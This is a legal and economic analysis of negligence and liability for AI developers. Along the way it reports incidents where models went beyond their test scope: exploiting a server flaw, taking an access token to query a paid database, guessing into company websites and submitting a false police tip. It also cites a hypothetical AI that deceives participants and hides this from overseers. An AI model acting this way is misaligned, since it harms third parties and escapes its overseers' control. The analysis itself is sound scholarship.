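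The September report contains evidence for both sides of this argument. Anthropic had already described milder forms of biased reasoning and reckless behaviour in the reports it publishes with new models. A victim could say that the company knew its models might do harm while pursuing a task, and should have made sure hacking tests were offline. Anthropic could reply that its checks before release had not revealed faults this severe, and that it had never tried an exercise with such mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

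The reply is better as a defence of Anthropic's tests than of its network security. Anthropic did not need a theory of how models reason to check whether a test was connected to the internet, and it believes the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But the misconfiguration does not explain every incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5. In nine of its 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

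Under the federal rules of evidence, victims of an accident cannot use a company's later improvements to prove that it was negligent. The rule exists so that companies are not afraid to fix their products. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, for example, describes a new Anthropic classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Victims of an earlier incident could not use the classifier to prove that Anthropic had been negligent. They could use it to show that such a tool was feasible, but only if Anthropic disputed that.

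Fathom argues that the field will have changed so much by the time a case reaches court that companies are unlikely to learn from the verdict what care then requires. This seems right for particular tests, which developers replace often. But a ruling that a developer must check its network connections or keep its logs would stay useful for longer.

### How well experts can judge quality

Jurors would depend heavily on expert witnesses, and published ratings of safety frameworks give some idea of how much those experts might agree. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

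The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than the written framework. For the summer 2025 edition, outside experts graded seven companies using 33 indicators, which included safety research and the companies' governance. The two ratings compare as follows for the five American and British developers that appear in both:

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
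|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Meta | 21% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C− |
| xAI | 16% | D |

Both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but they disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. A third rating, by AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta had made firmer written commitments, while Google DeepMind used more phrases that left it free to decide later. The other ratings gave credit for things outside the framework. In court, each developer could call an expert who preferred the criteria on which that developer did well.

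None of this measures how often two experts would give the same framework the same score. Stelling and colleagues had several researchers review the scores and revised them until little disagreement remained. This made the published figures more careful, but they don't show how much the reviewers differed at first. The framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42, had been written with help from SaferAI, the organisation behind the study.

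The bigger limitation for a court is that the scores measure only whether a commitment is present, not its quality. A developer can score well for setting danger thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model before release. The authors say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work. Victims' lawyers could obtain both, so a court might eventually judge a protocol better than any public rating has. The court would also need to know which version of the protocol a rating covered, since Anthropic's score predates the policy the company adopted in February 2026.

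The ratings are more useful for finding particular gaps. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and almost none had a process for discovering kinds of danger it had not already listed. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. Treating that score as the standard of care would be harsh, because none of the 12 came close. But under the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, a victim needs to show only that one missing precaution was reasonable, and a rival's use of it is good evidence that it was.

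Peer review gives a more direct measure of agreement between experts, because two groups can judge the same work separately. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same 166 papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and each rejected about half of those the other accepted.

Those committees were choosing the best research papers from a large pile, whereas a court must decide whether one safety process met a standard, with access to test results and testimony. But the experiment gives a reason to distrust a single confident expert when the question is close.

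### Judging with knowledge of the outcome

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested its effect on judgments of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). One group of volunteers played officials deciding whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Another group played jurors deciding, after a flood, whether the city had been negligent to go without it. Both groups saw essentially the same evidence about the risk. Only 24% of the officials thought the precaution was necessary, but 57% of the jurors found the city negligent.

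A third group also judged the city after the flood, but they were warned about hindsight and urged to consider how else events could have turned out. The warning made no significant difference. Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne found a similar gap in 1999 in a case about a train derailment that spilled a toxic chemical. About a third of people who judged the risk beforehand wanted the railway to take the precaution, while about two thirds of those who knew of the accident thought the railway should pay punitive damages.

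In the running example, moving from the sound process to the thorough one costs $60 million and prevents only $20 million of expected harm. Suppose the catastrophe leads jurors to overestimate the danger under both processes by the same factor. If that factor is more than three, the extra precautions will seem to prevent more than $60 million of harm, and a careful developer will look negligent for using the sound process.

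Some of the increase in people's risk estimates after a catastrophe may be reasonable. Suppose a developer thought a model was equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 1.9% chance of causing a catastrophe, for an average of 1%. After a catastrophe, the higher figure would be 19 times as likely to be true as the lower one, and the best estimate of the original chance would rise to about 1.8%. But the developer did not have that evidence when it released the model. A court should therefore use 1% to judge the developer's care, even if 1.8% is the better estimate of how dangerous the model was.

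Hindsight affects judges too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich described a lawsuit to 167 federal magistrate judges and told each one of three outcomes of the appeal. When asked which outcome they would have predicted, the judges were much more likely to choose the one they had been told. But in a later study of about 900 judges, the same researchers found that hindsight had little effect on rulings about whether the police had good enough grounds for a search. Those rulings follow a large body of precedent on particular facts. A judge deciding whether an AI developer was careful would have far less precedent to follow, at least in the early cases.

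Courts could reduce the influence of hindsight by asking narrower questions. Instead of asking whether the safety process was reasonable, a court could ask whether the developer tested the model's ability to attack industrial control systems and followed its own rule about the result. A judge could also appoint experts to grade documents written before the release by the developer and its rivals, without telling the experts which company caused the harm. Blind grading would be hard in a field this small, because many experts would recognise the documents and everybody would have heard of the catastrophe.

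Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler suggested in 1998 that courts could offset hindsight bias by demanding stronger proof of negligence. But this would help careless developers as well as careful ones. Victims of an AI catastrophe already have to explain a complicated system using evidence its maker controls, so a higher burden of proof could easily do more harm than the bias does.

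### Punishing a company for weighing the risk

Under the Hand formula, a company should compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Juries can be hostile to a company that has done this in writing. In 1973 an engineer at General Motors estimated that up to 500 people a year might die in fires after crashes in the company's cars. He valued each life at $200,000 and divided the total by 41 million cars, which came to about $2.40 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury saw his memo and awarded $4.9 billion to six people who had been burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. About $4.8 billion of that was punitive damages, which the judge later cut to $1.09 billion.

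In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a case about a car maker that had not fixed a deadly design flaw. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of the repair with the value of the lives it would save. Participants tended to award higher punitive damages against a company that had done this analysis. They also awarded more when the company had put a higher value on each life, although a higher value makes a company more willing to pay for safety. Viscusi suggests that jurors used the company's figure as a starting point and chose an award large enough to make the company notice.

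The participants read short summaries and did not deliberate as a jury would, so the size of the effect in a real trial is uncertain. But a developer's lawyers would have good reason to worry about a memo explaining why the company rejected the thorough process. Suppose the developer chose the sound process, and the memo created a 50% chance that jurors would add $5 billion in punitive damages after a catastrophe. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, writing the memo would cost the company $25 million on average. The company might therefore discuss the choice only in meetings, or not make the calculation at all.

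Either response would make the safety process worse. Engineers could not check each other's assumptions, new staff would not learn why the company had made its choices, and an auditor would have less to examine. Courts can only partly address this. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company that destroyed them to keep them from its opponent. That rule does not cover a company that never wrote the analysis.

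A legislature could keep risk analyses out of court. American law already does something similar in a few fields. Victims of a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a suit for damages, and federal law protects certain analyses that hospitals prepare to improve patient safety. In both cases, the underlying facts can still come out by other means, but that might not be true for an AI developer. If its analysis was the only record that staff had foreseen an attack on a water plant, excluding it would remove the victims' best evidence.

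It would be better to require developers to record their important safety decisions and to limit how juries can use the records. SB 1047 would have required detailed records of tests. A statute could add that comparing cost with risk is not in itself grounds for punitive damages, while still allowing victims to show that the company used false figures or ignored its own conclusions. Under that rule, jurors could have used the General Motors memo to judge whether the company had valued safety properly, but could not have punished it merely for making the comparison. Some jurors would probably do so anyway, so judges would have reason to review large punitive awards closely.

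### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 caused little damage, but one is simple enough to show how both sides would argue about a safety process. During an automated test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it might have seen somebody "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

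Claude's test instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. It told the police on 7 October, according to press reports, or on 8 October, according to its own note. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police found the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

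Nobody could win a negligence suit without a loss. But suppose officers had acted on the tip and an innocent person had been hurt. The victim's lawyer would start with the missing instruction about forms. Whoever wrote the list had realised that the model might act on real websites, and submitting forms is one of the most common ways to do that. Adding another line would have taken almost no effort, and using saved copies of webpages would have removed the danger completely. The lawyer could add that a model visiting pages at random will eventually reach a sensitive one, and that the 72 days would suggest nobody was checking what the model had done.

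Anthropic's lawyers would cite the five kinds of action that the instructions did forbid as evidence that the company had considered the risk. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, and Anthropic thinks it was producing example content for the task, not trying to mislead anyone. Before the incident, the company could have argued that the expected harm from a stray form submission was small and that tests on live websites reveal problems that saved pages might not. The tip also came a few days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, when developers had less reason to suspect their own tests.

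On the public evidence, the victim has the better argument about the instruction, because even a small risk justifies a precaution that takes almost no effort. It is harder to say whether using live websites was worth the risk without knowing what Anthropic learned from them. The company has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works, so it can evidently manage without live websites for a time. The argument about timing is also weaker than it looks, because one of Claude's break-ins happened in January and the transcript was in Anthropic's files for months before anyone found it.

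Victims of other incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) would need a different argument, because the models worked around obstacles. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos Preview, unable to reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis, used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. An extra line of instructions might not have stopped either model. The victims would have to argue for stronger containment or live monitoring. These cost more, and Anthropic could dispute whether they were practical at the time. Anthropic has since built a tool that blocked all the published cases in its own tests.

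Comparisons with its rivals would not help Anthropic much. In September, OpenAI published six reports of worrying behaviour by its models. In May, Google's Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites during a security test, and Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Anthropic could fairly say it had been more open than Google, but disclosing a failure afterwards does not show that the tests were careful. Similar failures at other companies may mean only that the whole industry was testing carelessly.

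The incidents also show that a good rating proves little. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-rated companies, disclosed some of the most serious break-ins of the year. They may have had more break-ins than other companies, or they may have searched more thoroughly and been more willing to publish what they found. Outsiders cannot tell which without comparable records from the other companies.

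A court would want several facts about the Philadelphia tip that are not public, including who approved the instructions, whether any employee had warned about forms, how many other forms Claude had submitted and whether the scan of 481 million transcripts had covered this test. Anthropic has withheld the names and some details of the other affected organisations, partly at their request. It is also unclear whether its safety protocol applied to the test. Such protocols are mainly about catastrophic risks, so Anthropic could have fully followed its own and still have been careless with a web form.

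## Proving that the defect contributed to the harm

Victims who sue for negligence must prove both factual and legal causation. Factual causation means that reasonable care would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. Legal causation, also called proximate cause, means that the harm was one of the dangers that made the conduct careless.

Suppose a developer skips a test of its model's hacking ability and releases the model a week early. If a criminal uses the model to poison a city's water, legal causation is fairly easy to prove, because the test was meant to prevent such attacks. Suppose instead that a customer's overloaded server catches fire while running the model during that first week. The fire would not have happened without the early release, but hacking tests do not guard against fires, so the developer would not be liable.

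Under strict liability, the residents would have to link their illness to the model, but not to any particular fault in the developer's process. Making payment depend on the quality of the process therefore gives victims one more thing to prove.

### A criminal between the developer and the victim

If one model refuses a criminal's request, the criminal can rephrase it, consult a textbook or try another company's model. To decide whether better safeguards would have prevented or reduced the harm, a court has to work out what the criminal would have done after a refusal, and the criminal may be dead, unidentified or unwilling to testify. The court can use logs to check whether the model explained a well-known technique or found a new flaw in the target's software, but it still has to estimate what the criminal would have managed without the model's help.

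The problem gets worse as the rest of the industry becomes more careless. If three models would all have helped with the attack, each developer could claim that its own safeguards were irrelevant because the criminal would have used a rival's model. Courts reject a similar excuse when two people carelessly start fires that merge and destroy a house, and hold both liable even if either fire would have been enough. The comparison is not exact, because the rival's model did no damage, but courts have the same reason not to let one company's carelessness excuse another's.

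Legal causation is also harder to prove when the immediate cause of the harm is a crime. Courts once tended to hold that a deliberate crime broke the causal link between a company's carelessness and the harm. Under the modern rule in the Restatements, the crime does not break that link if its likelihood is the reason the company's conduct counts as careless.

Judges have applied this idea very differently to terrorism. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, its owner sued fertiliser manufacturers, arguing that they could have made their product harder to detonate. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing also sued a manufacturer. Federal appeals courts rejected both suits, partly because they thought the bombers' crimes were too remote from the sale of fertiliser. But in 2003 a federal judge in New York allowed victims of the September 11 attacks, including people on the ground,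 to sue airlines and airport security companies. The judge considered a deadly crash a foreseeable result of careless screening, because screening exists to stop hijackers.

A developer would compare itself to the fertiliser manufacturers, but its own safety protocol could make this difficult. A protocol that names attacks on water systems as a danger is good evidence that the developer foresaw such attacks and meant to guard against them. Even so, Arnold's statement to senators proposing strict liability, published by the Institute for Law & AI, listed weak deterrence of criminal misuse as the first problem with existing law.

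### What different statutes would require victims to prove

Under Anthropic's 2024 framework, a developer would share liability if a weakness in its protocol materially contributed to the catastrophe. This could be easier to prove than ordinary factual causation, since a court might find a material contribution without being sure that a better protocol would have prevented the catastrophe. The victims would still have to trace the harm to a particular weakness.

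The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 defined a critical harm as one that the model, rather than the protocol, had "caused or materially enabled". To win the main civil penalty, the attorney general also had to show that the developer's violation of the law had caused harm or created an imminent danger. A developer whose model had materially enabled an attack could therefore have avoided the penalty if obeying the law would have made no difference.

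The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A developer would not have been responsible for harm from a model that merely repeated a chemistry textbook. It is less clear whether the exclusion would have applied to a model that collects scattered facts, corrects an attacker's mistakes and produces a working plan. The developer would argue that every fact was public, and the state would reply that no one had published the plan. The exclusion covered only information, so it would not have protected the developer of an agent that carried out the attack itself. Information also did not count as public merely because another model covered by the bill would provide it, which limited a developer's ability to argue that the attacker could have used a rival's model.

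SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could reliably trace a model's actions, and the resulting harm, back to that model.

The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a discussion draft concerning people harmed by AI agents, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan released the draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Three weeks earlier, after the Hugging Face breach, she and nine other House members had urged their leaders to respond to "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

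A clear right to sue could settle whether developers owe strangers a duty of care, but a stranger would still have to prove that a better safety process would have prevented the loss, unless a statute also changed the causal test or the burden of proof. The AI LEAD Act would make part of that change for defective products by permitting an inference that a design defect caused the harm, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

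When an agent causes harm on its own initiative, the developer cannot blame a criminal for misusing it, but may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *AB 316* (2025) that courts may struggle to decide whether harm was foreseeable when autonomous systems behave unpredictably. The law that followed, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the law's practical effect may be small.

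### How causation changes the incentive to take care

The running example has so far assumed that a careless developer pays for every catastrophe. Marcel Kahan showed in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989) that this changes under factual causation, because the developer pays only for catastrophes that reasonable care would have prevented. The weak process leads to a catastrophe 2% of the time and the sound one 1% of the time, so half of the catastrophes under the weak process would have happened anyway. If the developer pays only for the other half, its expected bill falls from $200 million to $100 million. That is still more than the $40 million cost of the sound process, so the developer still takes care.

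The bigger change affects developers that fall slightly short of the standard. The patchy process costs $10 million and leaves a 1.8% chance of catastrophe, while a nearly sound process costs $38 million and leaves a 1.03% chance. The table shows the developer's total expected cost, including the process itself.

| Safety process | If a careless developer pays for all harm | If it pays only for harm that care would have prevented |
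|---|---|---|
| Weak | $200 million | $100 million |
| Patchy | $190 million | $90 million |
| Nearly sound | $141 million | $41 million |
| Sound | $40 million | $40 million |

A developer that chooses the nearly sound process saves $2 million. If it must then pay for all harm, its total cost still rises by $101 million. Under Kahan's analysis, it pays only for the $3 million of extra harm, so its total cost rises by $1 million and liability no longer jumps sharply at the legal standard.

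Without the jump, some of the courts' mistakes do less damage. Suppose a court wrongly demands the thorough process, which costs $100 million and leaves $80 million of expected harm. If a developer with the sound process had to pay for all harm, it would switch to the thorough process to avoid liability. Under Kahan's analysis, it would pay only for the $20 million of expected harm that the thorough process would have prevented. Its total cost would then be $60 million, less than the $100 million cost of the thorough process, so it would rightly keep the sound one.

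However, with the smaller bill, failures of proof can more easily remove the developer's incentive to take care. Victims may be unable to prove that care would have prevented the catastrophe, even in cases where it would have. If they succeed in fewer than 40% of those cases, the weak process becomes cheaper for the developer than the sound one. If a careless developer had to pay for all harm, this would happen only if victims won fewer than 20% of their cases.

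Kahan's result also depends on courts being able to tell which catastrophes care would have prevented. Suppose a court knows only that the chance of catastrophe is 2% with the weak process and 1% with the sound one. The chance that the sound process would have prevented a given catastrophe is then exactly 50%, but victims have to show that it is more than 50%. They would lose every case, so the developer would choose the weak process. If the weak process had a 2.1% chance of catastrophe instead, the chance that the sound process would have prevented it would be about 52%, and victims would win every case.

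Many states avoid this all-or-nothing result in some medical cases by compensating a patient for a lost chance of survival. A similar rule for AI would make the developer pay half the damages after each catastrophe, which would bring its expected bill back to $100 million. Courts have mostly limited the rule to medicine, so a legislature would probably have to extend it.

### Two skipped tests and a theft

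Suppose a protocol requires a developer to test its model's ability to attack industrial control systems, and forbids release if the model scores above a set limit. The developer skips the test, and a criminal uses the model to attack a water plant. Experts later run the test on a stored copy of the model, which scores far above the limit. This result would be strong evidence that the test would have stopped the release. Victims of most accidents cannot rerun events this way. The developer should not escape liability by saying it would have released the model anyway, because the court compares its conduct with what a careful developer would have done. It would have a better defence if the attacker could have done the same with public information alone.

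Now suppose the model passes when the experts run the test. The developer was just as careless, but running the test would not have revealed the danger, so the residents cannot recover for the skipped test under ordinary negligence law or Anthropic's framework. They would have to find another fault, such as poor monitoring. Under strict liability, the developer would pay. The negligence result fits the purpose of damages, which is to encourage precautions that work, though it may seem too lenient. A state that wants developers to run every promised test can fine them for skipping one, as Illinois will be able to do without waiting for harm.

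In many cases nobody will know what the test would have found, perhaps because the developer changed the model or deleted it. California's highest court faced a similar lack of evidence in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), after a father and son drowned, unseen, in a motel pool. The motel had provided neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one. A lifeguard would have been a witness, so the court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths. A court could likewise require a developer that skipped a promised test to prove that the test would not have prevented the harm. This would be fairest where the developer's own failure had destroyed the evidence.

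If hackers steal the model's weights, strip out its safeguards and sell it to the attacker, the skipped test may not matter, because the thieves would probably have removed any safeguards the developer added in response to it. The residents would need to show that reasonable security would have kept the thieves out. That would be easy if the developer had left the weights on a poorly protected server, and hard if the thieves worked for an intelligence service that could defeat the best available security. SB 1047 covered harm from a developer's storage of a model and required security measures that took sophisticated attackers into account.

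Poor security is careless because it risks theft, so neither the theft nor the later attack should break the legal link between the poor security and the harm. The thieves' changes to the model need not break it either. Under a model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), the developer counts as the manufacturer unless somebody else "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the AI model. Removing safeguards is a substantial but foreseeable change, so the developer would still count as the manufacturer.

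### Dividing the damages with the criminal

Even if victims prove causation, the developer may not owe full damages. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect all their damages from any one liable defendant, which can then try to recover the others' shares. Many states have restricted this rule, so a developer might owe only the percentage that a jury assigns to it. If the jury assigned the rest to terrorists, victims would likely go without that share, because terrorists can rarely pay for a catastrophe.

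Making a developer pay only for its share of the fault can undo the incentive to take care. Under Kahan's analysis, the weak process has an expected bill of $100 million. If juries assigned the developer 20% of the fault, the bill would fall to $20 million, and the developer would save money by not spending $40 million on the sound process.

Juries sometimes put most of the blame on someone other than the criminal. In 2005 a New York jury found the World Trade Center's owner, the Port Authority, 68% at fault for the 1993 bombing and the terrorists 32%. The authority had received warnings about its underground car park, where the bomb exploded. New York's highest court overturned the result in 2011 because the authority had government immunity, a defence that an AI company would not have. But another jury could easily have reversed the percentages, because there is no formula for comparing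 carelessness with murder.

The Third Restatement offers a better rule for these cases. A defendant that carelessly fails to protect someone against a particular intentional crime owes the criminal's share of the damages as well as its own. A legislature could apply this rule to developers whose defective safeguards allowed an attack. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would make every frontier developer in the chain jointly and severally liable, then divide the cost among them by each one's "proximate causal contribution". If one company trained a model and another made it more dangerous, the victims could collect damages before the two companies settled their shares.

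### Suits over violence by chatbot users

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen lawsuits in August alleging that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death, mental distress or a "dangerous public nuisance". A judge deciding whether such a suit can go forward normally assumes that its factual claims are true, so early rulings do not settle whether a chatbot caused the harm.

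In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide, and the court allowed a product liability claim to proceed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether a defect contributed to his death. Cases in which a user attacks someone else raise a further difficulty, because the victim may never have used the chatbot and the user chose to attack.

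Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot on the app Replika about his plan, and it had encouraged him. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), the judge in his criminal case found that this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. That finding might help to show a material contribution, but the judge was sentencing Chail and did not decide whether he would have gone ahead anyway or whether the company had been careless.

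In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was conspiring against him, and that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into a week. To win on the testing claim, the estate would have to show that longer testing would have revealed the problem, that a careful company would have fixed it, and that the son would then probably not have killed her. His conversations with ChatGPT may help prove the last point, but OpenAI can argue that his illness would have led to violence anyway.

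Families of victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 have also sued OpenAI. The company had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content, but had not told the police. The ban makes it easier to argue that OpenAI could have foreseen violence. But to prove factual causation, the families would need evidence of what the police would have done with a warning in June, and whether that would have prevented the shooting eight months later.

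## Setting damages that deter and can be paid

Victims who prove causation can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything a court would award. If such a company causes a catastrophe, its victims bear the rest of the loss. Because the company would not pay for that part, it has too little reason to prevent the catastrophe.

### The judgment-proof problem

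Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person has the same reason to be careful as if the harm were only $30,000, because either accident would cost them $30,000.

In the running example, the developer could pay for a $10 billion catastrophe. Suppose instead that the developer is worth only $3 billion. Under strict liability, the weak process gives it a 2% chance of losing $3 billion, an expected cost of $60 million. The sound process costs $40 million and leaves a 1% chance of the same loss, for a total expected cost of $70 million. The developer therefore chooses the weak process, although the sound one would be $60 million cheaper for society. If the catastrophe happened, victims would receive $3 billion and bear the other $7 billion.

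Negligence works better here. The weak process still costs the developer $60 million, but the sound one costs only $40 million, because a careful developer owes nothing. Care halves the developer's chance of losing everything to a lawsuit under strict liability and eliminates it under negligence.

This advantage depends on making a careless developer pay for every catastrophe. If the developer pays only for catastrophes that taking care would have prevented, as in Kahan's analysis, the weak process costs it $30 million and it goes back to being careless.

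| Rule | Weak process | Sound process | Wealth needed before the developer chooses the sound process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $60m | $70m | $4 billion |
| Negligence, paying for all harm | $60m | $40m | $2 billion |
| Negligence, paying only for harm that care would have prevented | $30m | $40m | $4 billion |

The last column is the $40 million cost of the sound process divided by the reduction in the chance of having to pay. That reduction is two percentage points under simple negligence and one point under the other two rules.

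These figures leave out an effect described in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*. A company that spends money on safety has less left for victims to collect, which makes safety slightly cheaper for a company that expects to lose everything. The article finds that strict liability can then lead to more care than a negligence rule. The effect is tiny in this example, because spending $40 million on safety lowers the expected payment under strict liability by $400,000.

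Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014), in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, would keep the advantage of negligence by extending the lost-chance rule from medical cases. After any catastrophe, a developer with the weak process would owe half the damages, or $5 billion, because there is a 50% chance that its carelessness was the cause. It has only $3 billion to pay with, so the weak process again costs it $60 million on average, and it chooses the sound one.

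Proportional damages also work better when a court demands too much care. Suppose the developer is worth $3.5 billion and the court wrongly requires the thorough process. If a careless developer owed full damages, the weak process would cost it $70 million, the sound one $75 million and the thorough one $100 million, so it would choose the weak one. Under proportional damages, the sound process would cost only $60 million, because the thorough process would have prevented just a fifth of the catastrophes that still happen under the sound one. The developer would then choose the sound process, even though it would be liable for less.

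A lack of assets also weakens designs that adjust the amount of damages for safety quality. Doubling the damages for a poor process has no effect on a company that cannot pay the original sum. Halving them for a good process doesn't help either, because $5 billion is still more than the developer has. The discount would have to exceed 80% to make the sound process cheaper. For a developer this small, safety quality matters mainly when it determines whether the company owes any damages.

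### Damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

Some catastrophes would be too large for any company to pay for, and the worst would leave no working court to hear the case. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging developers for these risks earlier. When a model causes a smaller accident that the developer can pay for, and the accident suggests that something much worse could have happened, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

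Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that using the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Weil would split that amount among the participants, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

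That award is too small for Weil's purpose unless the smaller accident was certain to happen. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $1 billion. It also has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million accident that the developer could pay for. If the court added $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay only 1% of that, or $10 million. The court would have to add $100 billion for the expected payment to reach $1 billion.

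The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the same answer. A plaintiff's punitive damages *S* are

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

Here *N* is the expected harm that nobody could pay for, *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *CT* is the total payable harm the developer should have expected. In the example, *N* is $1 billion, *CP* is $500 million and *CT* is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million. *CP* is 100 times *CT*, so the award is 100 times *N*, or $100 billion. Weil later describes *CT* as the harm the system has actually done, which would reduce the award to $1 billion. Only the first definition makes developers expect to pay for the risk they create.

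The last part of the formula measures how closely an accident is related to the larger risk. *EP* is high if the precautions that would have prevented this accident would also reduce the chance of catastrophe, and *EA* is the average for all payable accidents. Suppose a model could cause two kinds of $500 million accident, each with a 1% chance. In one it evades its monitors and breaks into a bank, and in the other it makes billing errors. If *EP* is 1 for the break-in and 0.2 for the errors, the court would add about $83 billion after the break-in and $17 billion after the errors. The developer would still expect to pay $1 billion in total, but would have far more reason to prevent the break-in.

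Under this scheme, the quality of a developer's safety process directly affects the damages it owes. A developer that halved the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe would owe $50 billion instead of $100 billion after the smaller accident, even under the strict liability that Weil favours.

But a developer may also be unable to pay a $100 billion award. If the smaller accident has a 1% chance of happening, a developer worth $3 billion would expect to lose only $30 million, however large the award. If the chance were 20%, the court would need to add only $5 billion. The proposal therefore suits rich developers, and models that would probably cause modest accidents long before a catastrophe.

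### The limits on punitive damages

Weil would drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, because a developer can create an enormous uninsurable risk without either. He relies on an older economic argument. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) concluded that such damages usually make sense as a deterrent only when the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. *Deterrence and Damages* gives the standard rule: divide the harm by the chance of punishment. A company with a 25% chance of being punished should pay four times the harm.

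In the running example, if victims could prove their case only 30% of the time, total damages of $33 billion would bring the developer's expected cost under the weak process back to $200 million. On this view, the multiplier should depend on how easily a developer can avoid blame. Poor logs would increase the multiplier, but an unusually bad safety process would not if everyone knew whose model had caused the harm. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages punish the right people, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the employees at fault.

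Weil extends this argument from harm that escapes a lawsuit to harm that never occurs. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he concedes that no precedent supports basing punitive damages on unrealised risks. He told Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that judges are unlikely to make the change, since they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell either. A state legislature could remove the recklessness requirement.

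The federal Constitution is a harder obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle a claim, leaving its customer facing a judgment far above his policy limit. A Utah jury awarded $145 million in punitive damages, and the state's highest court upheld the award although compensatory damages were only $1 million. That court cited testimony that the insurer would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases, which is close to Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning. The US Supreme Court overturned the award, saying that few awards of ten or more times compensatory damages would be constitutional and that the limit could be lower when compensatory damages were already substantial.

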